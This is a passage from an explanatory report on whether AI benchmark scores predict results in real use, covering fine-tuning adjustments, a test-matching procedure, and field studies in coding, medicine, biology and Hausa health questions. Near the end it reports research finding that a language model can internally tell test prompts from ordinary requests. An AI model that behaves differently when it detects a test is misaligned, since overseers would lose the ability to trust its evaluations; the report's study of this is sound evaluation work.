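| Older models with and without fine-tuning, MMLU | 8.6 | 0.6 |
| Older models with and without fine-tuning, GSM8K | 22.3 | 0.6 |

Another experiment suggests that much of the newer models' lead on MMLU came from being better at multiple-choice questions, not necessarily from knowing more. When the software compared the probabilities the models assigned to the possible answers, instead of listing the answers as options, the lead shrank from 6.8 points to 0.8. On a test of school science questions, switching from probabilities to multiple choice widened the gap from 0.1 points to 12.0.

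The adjusted score measures what a model achieves after a particular amount of preparation, which is useful to someone who plans to fine-tune it for a similar task. It doesn't predict how the unmodified model will perform, and a user who can't fine-tune benefits from a newer model's familiarity with the format. It also doesn't show that the models had equal skills beforehand, because 600,000 mathematics examples may teach mathematics as well as a format. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs a lot of fine-tuning and that suitable data may be expensive or unavailable.

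The same preparation makes different benchmarks rank models more similarly. In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) fine-tuned models on each benchmark's own training data. According to the Paper Notes summary of the work, the average rank correlation (Kendall's τ) between 24 benchmarks rose from 0.52 to 0.76 for 61 models. Ignoring ties, this means two benchmarks put a pair of models in the same order 88% of the time on average, up from 76%. Zhang and colleagues still consider direct testing useful for judging whether a model is ready to deploy.

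The choice of fine-tuning data can change the result. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) fine-tuned one small model separately on 1,000 examples from each of four sources, and its accuracy on 500 mathematics problems varied by more than 16 points. They propose reinforcement learning on the test questions instead. The model first learns the format from one labelled example, then answers each of the other questions many times and is rewarded for answers that agree with the majority. Scores varied by less than 1 point with the choice of example and were nearly the same on questions held out from training.

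Wang and Heckel applied this adaptation to Qwen2.5-Math-7B and to versions of it that other groups had fine-tuned for reasoning. The fine-tuned versions initially led the base model by an average of 27 points, but this lead almost disappeared after the adaptation. Some of the 27 points may be due to differences in test conditions, because the scores come from different papers. The version trained on answers from DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, kept its lead, so familiarity with the task does not explain every improvement.

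On a clinical diagnosis test, base models scored low at first but were about as accurate as doctors after adaptation. An estimate of what the model could do should use the score after adaptation, but a hospital that installs the model without adapting it would get the lower accuracy.

### A procedure for matching the test

1. Decide whether the result should be a forecast or a ceiling.
2. Write down the deployed configuration: the model version and precision, prompt and template, tools, memory, reasoning effort, limits on length and time, number of attempts, and languages. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, recommends stating the software wrapper, tools and decoding settings with any claim about capability.
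3. Draw a random sample of tasks from real use, and write down what counts as success before running any of them.
4. Check the test itself. An agent that does nothing should fail, and repeated runs show how much scores vary by chance. If a language model judges the answers, people should check a sample, because the judge that Grynets and colleagues used changed its verdict on 16.2% of repeated items.
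5. Run the deployed configuration, then change one condition at a time on the same tasks.
6. Run the important changes together as well, since their effects may not add up.
7. Report the range of scores with the conditions that produced each one.

A random sample of real requests rarely contains enough examples of uncommon but serious tasks. If emergencies make up 2% of requests, a sample of 400 will contain about eight. The engineer can test 100 emergencies separately and give their score a weight of 0.02 in the average. Past requests may also differ from future ones, because people may have learned not to ask the old system for things it did badly. A short trial with users before release can show which tasks they bring to the new system.

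Tasks that the system once failed are useful for checking later versions, as Meng recommends, but they should stay out of the random sample. They were chosen because the system failed them, so including them would make the forecast too low.

### A worked example

Suppose a company has an assistant that answers customers' questions in English and Spanish. It gets one attempt, has 30 seconds and can't search the web. The model's developer reports a score of 90% on English questions, with web search, five minutes per question and three attempts. The company draws 400 questions at random from last month's records, 280 in English and 120 in Spanish, and gets these invented results:

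| Condition changed | Correct answers | Score |
|---|---|---|
| None (deployed configuration) | 302 | 75.5% |
| Five minutes instead of 30 seconds | 318 | 79.5% |
| Web search | 322 | 80.5% |
| Three attempts, any correct one counts | 338 | 84.5% |
| All three changes | 352 | 88.0% |
| Deployed configuration, incomplete answers count as wrong | 278 | 69.5% |

Together, the three changes add 12.5 points, less than the 18-point sum of their separate gains, because they correct some of the same mistakes. Of the 280 English questions, the assistant gets 224 (80%) right in the deployed configuration and 252 (90%) with all three changes. The second score matches the developer's 90%, so the company's English questions are probably not much harder than the developer's.

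Web search looks worth adding to the product. It corrected 32 wrong answers and made 12 right answers wrong, a net gain of about 3 standard errors, (32 − 12) / √(32 + 12). The score with three attempts doesn't reflect what customers would get, because they can't tell which of the three answers is right.

The company should report a forecast of 75.5%, with a margin of about 4 points, or 69.5% if customers need complete answers. It can add that the model reaches at least 88% with more time, search and attempts. It should give the scores by language, 80% for English and 65% for Spanish, because the forecast depends on the mix of questions. If Spanish grows from 30% to 50% of all questions, the forecast falls to 72.5% even if the assistant stays the same.

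## How well evaluation scores have predicted results in use

The company in the worked example can check its 75.5% forecast after release by scoring a sample of the assistant's live answers. Few organisations publish such checks, so most of the evidence compares models' test scores with the results people got using similar models for similar work. In programming, medicine and laboratory biology, people have often gained less than would be expected from the scores. Forecasts of scores on one test from scores on another have been more accurate. Most of these studies concern models from 2024 and 2025, so the gaps may differ for newer ones.

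### Code that passes its tests

SWE-bench Verified gives a model 500 real problems from open-source software projects and runs automatic tests on each solution. METR (2026) tested whether a score of 60%, for example, means that a model could resolve 60% of real problems. Four maintainers, the people who decide which changes enter a project, reviewed 296 pull requests (proposed code changes) that five models had written for 95 of the problems. The models dated from mid-2024 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) to September 2025 (Claude Sonnet 4.5).

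The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each change. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had previously accepted, and approved only 68% of them. Their verdicts are evidently somewhat subjective, so METR divided each model's approval rate by 68%. A model with 34% of its changes approved gets 50%.

The automatic score was on average 24 points higher (standard error 2.7) than the rate at which maintainers accepted the changes, after adjusting for the maintainers' inconsistency. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points. METR concludes that, even with the adjustment, maintainers would reject roughly half of the changes that pass the tests. Some of the rejected changes only had poor style, but others broke something else or did not solve the problem. The tests rarely failed a change that should have passed. In a small check of changes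 that had failed, the tests were wrong on only 1 of 27 problems.

The models may still be capable of acceptable work, since each had only one attempt, while a human developer would normally revise a change after a reviewer's comments. It is also unclear whether the gap is growing. Acceptance rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test score, but the difference was only 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1, among models that led the field when they came out.

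### Developers with and without AI

A change that a maintainer accepts may still save nobody any time. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, measured time directly in a randomised trial that METR ran with tools from February to June 2025. Sixteen developers listed 246 real tasks, averaging two hours, in projects they had worked on for five years on average. For each task, a simulated coin toss decided whether the developer could use AI. Those who could mostly used Cursor Pro, a code editor with AI features, and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The trial estimated

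S = (average time with AI allowed / average time with AI forbidden) − 1

so a negative value means that AI saved time.

| Source of the figure | Change in time |
|---|---|
| Forecast by economists | −39% |
| Forecast by machine-learning experts | −38% |
| Forecast by the developers | −24% |
| Developers' own estimate afterwards | −20% |
| Measured | +19% |

The 95% confidence interval for the measured slowdown runs from 2% to 39%. The developers still believed afterwards that AI had made them faster, so a survey of users would have wrongly indicated a speedup.

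Test results had also suggested a speedup. The best models of the time solved 40% to 52% of SWE-bench Verified, and METR (2025) had recently found that AI systems could complete tasks that take people one to two hours, about as long as those in the trial. These results are compatible with the slowdown because a benchmark counts how often a model finishes a self-contained task alone, while the trial measured how much an expert gains from using the model, after subtracting the time spent instructing it and checking its work. The experts knew their projects well, and the projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code and had strict standards. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five, evidence against six and no clear answer for the rest. They warn against applying the result to other settings or later models.

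A follow-up experiment has not settled how much time developers save with later AI tools. METR (2026) began it in August 2025 and collected data on more than 800 tasks from 57 developers, ten of whom had been in the first trial. The returning developers took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new ones took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, so neither result clearly shows an effect.

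METR considers these data unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and a pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour probably added to the refusals. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One participant completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without it.

An experiment can understate the time AI saves if developers leave out tasks on which it helps. Suppose AI halves the time for half of a developer's tasks and does nothing for the rest, and all the tasks would take equally long without it. The true saving is 25%. If the developer leaves half of the tasks on which AI helps out of the experiment, such tasks make up a third of those measured, and the measured saving falls to 17%. METR therefore thinks that developers now gain more than its estimates show,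 but calls the data very weak evidence of how much more.

Larger trials of an earlier kind of tool found a clearer gain. Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025) combined randomised experiments with 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a third company. Access to an assistant that suggests code completions raised the number of completed tasks by 26% (standard error 10 percentage points), and less experienced developers gained more. That pattern fits the slowdown among METR's experts, but the two studies also used different measures. Developers can raise a count of finished tasks by splitting work into smaller pieces, which is why Becker and colleagues had the tasks written down before random assignment.

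### From written code to used software

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company asked its engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The developers used Cursor and Claude Code, and Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 during that time. Among the 564 developers with at least three active months, average monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times the baseline.

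AI probably did not cause the whole increase, since other things at the company changed too. He and colleagues therefore compared the change in each developer's output after first using AI with the change over the same months among colleagues whose use had not changed. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46 at the level of use reached in April 2026. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI, and the rest of the increase came with accumulated use. But busy developers also accumulate more use, so part of this later increase may reflect higher output leading to more use.

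Two stricter methods, which compared each adopter only with developers who had not yet adopted, estimated average gains since adoption of about 14% and 18%. Neither estimate clearly differed from zero. He and colleagues argue that these methods understate an effect that grows with time. The direction of the effect is better established than its size. The company did not limit spending on AI tools, which made it an unusually favourable place to look for an effect.

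The extra code moved work onto reviewers. Pull requests grew 3.1-fold but human reviewers only 1.5-fold, so the load on each reviewer doubled. People reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, while an AI tool reviewed 84%, up from 19%. The share that developers later reversed did not rise, which is some evidence against a sudden drop in quality. But counting reversals misses unnoticed faults and code that will be hard to maintain.

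The gain also varied with the age of the code. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in repositories (separate bodies of code) created since 2022, but the estimated gain in older ones was 12% and not clearly different from zero. Age may not be the cause, because newer repositories also used more modern technology. The pattern is still consistent with the slowdown in METR's trial, which took place in large, mature projects.

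A pull request is an intermediate product. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed the later stages for more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site that hosts software projects, between 2022 and 2026. It matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. The table gives the combined effect of code completion, agents that work alongside the developer and agents that work unattended.

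| Output | Multiple of the level without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Commits rose by 180% and releases by 30%. The number of new apps also grew in three of four large app marketplaces and changed little in the fourth, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not grow in any of them. Either many of the new apps are poor or people take time to find them, and the data don't show which. The data also exclude most software that companies write for their own use.

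Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains to the human work at each stage, such as reviewing code and preparing a release. Their estimates imply that AI output is a poor substitute for this work, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.25. With equal weights, which are an assumption made here for simplicity, the corresponding formula is

output = (½ · A⁻³ + ½ · H⁻³)^(−1/3)

A is the amount of AI-assisted work and H the amount of human work, and both start at 1. Raising A to 2.8 raises output to only 1.24, and even unlimited AI-assisted work would raise it to no more than 1.26 unless the human part speeds up too. In such a process, a model with a much better coding score hardly changes how much software a team releases.

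### Doctors, laboratory novices and researchers

In a 2024 randomised trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh and colleagues gave 50 doctors written cases to diagnose. Half could consult GPT-4 as well as the usual references. The doctors with GPT-4 scored a median of 76%, compared with 74% for the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it.

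A simple model shows how so much of the advantage can disappear. Let h be the share of cases that a doctor gets right alone and a the share that the AI gets right. If the doctor adopts the AI's answer in a share c of the cases where they disagree, regardless of who is right, the pair's accuracy is

h + c · (a − h)

If the doctor alone scores 74% (h) and the AI alone scores 90% (a), the pair reaches 76% when the doctor gives way in one disagreement out of eight. This is only a rough fit because the trial graded reasoning as well as final answers. A doctor who could tell the AI's good advice from its bad advice would do better than the formula predicts, and could score higher than the AI. The AI's own score does not measure how doctors will treat its advice.

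A 2025 follow-up, *From Tool to Teammate*, changed how doctors and AI worked together. The doctor and the AI each assessed the case independently, and the AI then described where they agreed and disagreed. Among 70 clinicians, those who used this procedure averaged 85% when the AI gave its opinion first and 82% when the doctor did, compared with 75% using ordinary references. The AI alone scored 90%. Both trials used written cases, so neither measured patient outcomes.

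Physical work requires skills that a written test doesn't measure. In a trial that Hong and colleagues reported in February 2026, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted a series of biology tasks, some with language models from mid-2025 and some with only the internet. Only 5.2% of the AI group and 6.6% of the internet-only group completed the core sequence, or about four people and five. With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed even a doubling of the completion rate. The AI group did better on one task, growing cells, at 69% against 55%, but this difference could also have been due to chance. The trial is therefore weak evidence that AI gives no help, but it does show that help from a capable model was far from enough for most novices to complete the core sequence.

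In open-ended research, experts also have to decide whether a finding is sound and worth having. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, July 2026) examined this using two unpublished research questions in machine learning. Agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 did all the engineering, but the researchers who had written the original papers rejected both results. Two cases are too few to estimate a success rate, but they suggest that a high score for research engineering should not be treated as a score for research.

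### Other languages and harder tasks

A score can also fail to predict results when no person mediates between the model and the result. In *Safety That Does Not Transfer*, Gabriel, Olawuyi and colleagues (2026) wrote 12 questions about malaria, sickle cell disease and tuberculosis in English and in Hausa, which tens of millions of people speak in northern Nigeria and the Sahel. They gave the questions to one large Gemini model and five small models of the kind a clinic without reliable internet could run. Two fluent Hausa speakers scored the 128 answers against Nigerian treatment guidelines, from 2 (correct) through 0 (wrong) to −1 (harmful).

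| Models | English | Hausa |
|---|---|---|
| Five small models, average | 1.57 | −0.03 |
| Large model | 2.00 | 1.75 |

Two of the small models had extra medical training but did no better in Hausa than the others. Their English scores would have misled a clinic that relied on them. The average also combines different kinds of failure. One model mostly ran out of time without answering, another sometimes replied in Swahili, and others gave fluent but wrong advice, which a patient is more likely to follow.

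The study is small and involved no real users. The second rater scored the small models at 0.18 in Hausa instead of −0.03, so the evidence that their answers are harmful on average is much weaker than the evidence for the large gap between them and the Gemini model. The raters also disagreed about whether an unintelligible answer to an emergency counts as harmful. The share of harmful answers from the small models in Hausa was 38% if such answers count and 25% if they don't.

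Enevoldsen, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic*, had more success in predicting scores across languages. They wrote 100 templates for school mathematics problems in each of 15 languages and generated 20 versions of each, with the same underlying calculations throughout. For each language in turn, they fitted a statistical model to the results in the other 14 and predicted every AI model's accuracy in the one left out. In outline, if p is the chance of a correct answer,

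ln(p / (1 − p)) = strength of the AI model + ease of the language + ease of the problem

The strength depends on the AI model's size and on whether it reasons before answering. A language's ease depends on how much web text exists in it and how closely its grammar resembles English grammar. In the full version, these factors can also affect each other.

The predictions had a correlation of 0.96 with the measured accuracies across 768 pairs of model and language, and their typical error was 5.98 points. The correlation is high partly because the models ranged from weak to strong. A simpler prediction from averages had an error of nearly 10 points. Testing on 10 templates in the new language reduced the typical error to 4.19 points.

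Some individual predictions were far off. Apertus-70B, an open model from Switzerland, scored 23% in English, against a prediction of 75% based on its size and the language. The language features explained 92% of the differences in difficulty between languages, but only 23% of the variation in how unusually well or badly particular models did in particular languages. The method is therefore better for planning where to test than for approving a particular model.

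Larger models also lost less accuracy in languages with little web text. This agrees with the Hausa results, although Hausa was not one of the 15 languages and the problems covered only school mathematics. Enevoldsen and colleagues say that a high score on these problems is not evidence that a model is usable in a language.

Another kind of prediction goes from easy tasks to hard ones. Once all strong models solve every problem in a test, their scores no longer distinguish them, but the way they solve the problems still might. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) describes the following method:

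1. Collect transcripts in which older models, whose ability on harder tasks is known, solve easy tasks correctly.
2. Collect a new model's correct solutions to the same tasks.
3. Have a language model compare old and new transcripts in pairs and judge which shows more ability.
4. Use the older models to convert these judgements into a prediction of the new model's ability on the harder tasks.

For 16 models from late 2025 and early 2026, the method's predictions had an average squared error of 0.26 on the study's scale of ability. Predicting that every new model would match the average ability of the older ones gave an error of 1.37. The method worked best in coding and cybersecurity, while its advantage in science and mathematics could have been due to chance. In a separate coding test, it also predicted better than the simple average for all six commercial models, even without access to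 their private reasoning.

The same method failed badly in mathematics when the first reasoning models appeared in early 2025. Its squared error was 6.20 for those models, which it always underestimated, and 0.24 for other models of the same period. Hiding the reasoning from the judge removed only about half of the error. A rule fitted to one generation of models can stop predicting well when developers change how they train the next, much as the line relating two classifier accuracies must be re-estimated for each shift.

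### Judging whether a score will carry over

In the more accurate forecasts, the evaluation and the result it predicted involved the same kind of task, the same scoring method and no user. The field studies differed from the evaluations in several of these conditions at once, so they cannot show how much each one mattered. For instance, SWE-bench and METR's trial differed in the projects used, the measure of success and the role of the human expert.

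A few comparisons come closer to isolating one cause. The maintainers judged the same code that had passed the automatic tests, so the 24-point gap could come from a different standard of success but not from harder tasks. In diagnosis, the gain was larger when the two opinions were combined in a new way, although the doctors and the AI system were also different. The medical content stayed the same in the Hausa questions, and the large model answered them well, so the language alone did not make them impossible.

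A model may also behave differently when it is being tested. In *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) found internal signals in a language model that distinguish test prompts from ordinary requests. This makes good behaviour in a test weaker evidence of good behaviour in use.

When the tasks and the scoring match, an engineer can combine a published forecast with a small sample of her own. Let f be the forecast with standard error s, and m the measured score with standard error t. If the two errors are independent and neither figure is biased, the best combination is

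(f/s² + m/t²) / (1/s² + 1/t²)

Suppose the forecast success rate is 70%, with a standard error of 6 points, and the system gets 80 of 100 local tasks right, with a standard error of 4 points. The combined estimate is about 77%, with a standard error of 3.3 points. If the two figures had differed by 20 points or more, it would be better to distrust the forecast and test more local tasks than to average them.

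No such formula can turn an accuracy score into hours saved, software released or patients correctly treated. Measuring those outcomes requires a trial with the people who will use the system. The organisation should first write down the tasks and the measure of success, then randomly assign who may use AI or which tasks they may use it for. It should count the time of everyone the change affects, including reviewers. It should also start the trial early in the rollout, while enough people are still willing to work without the tool.
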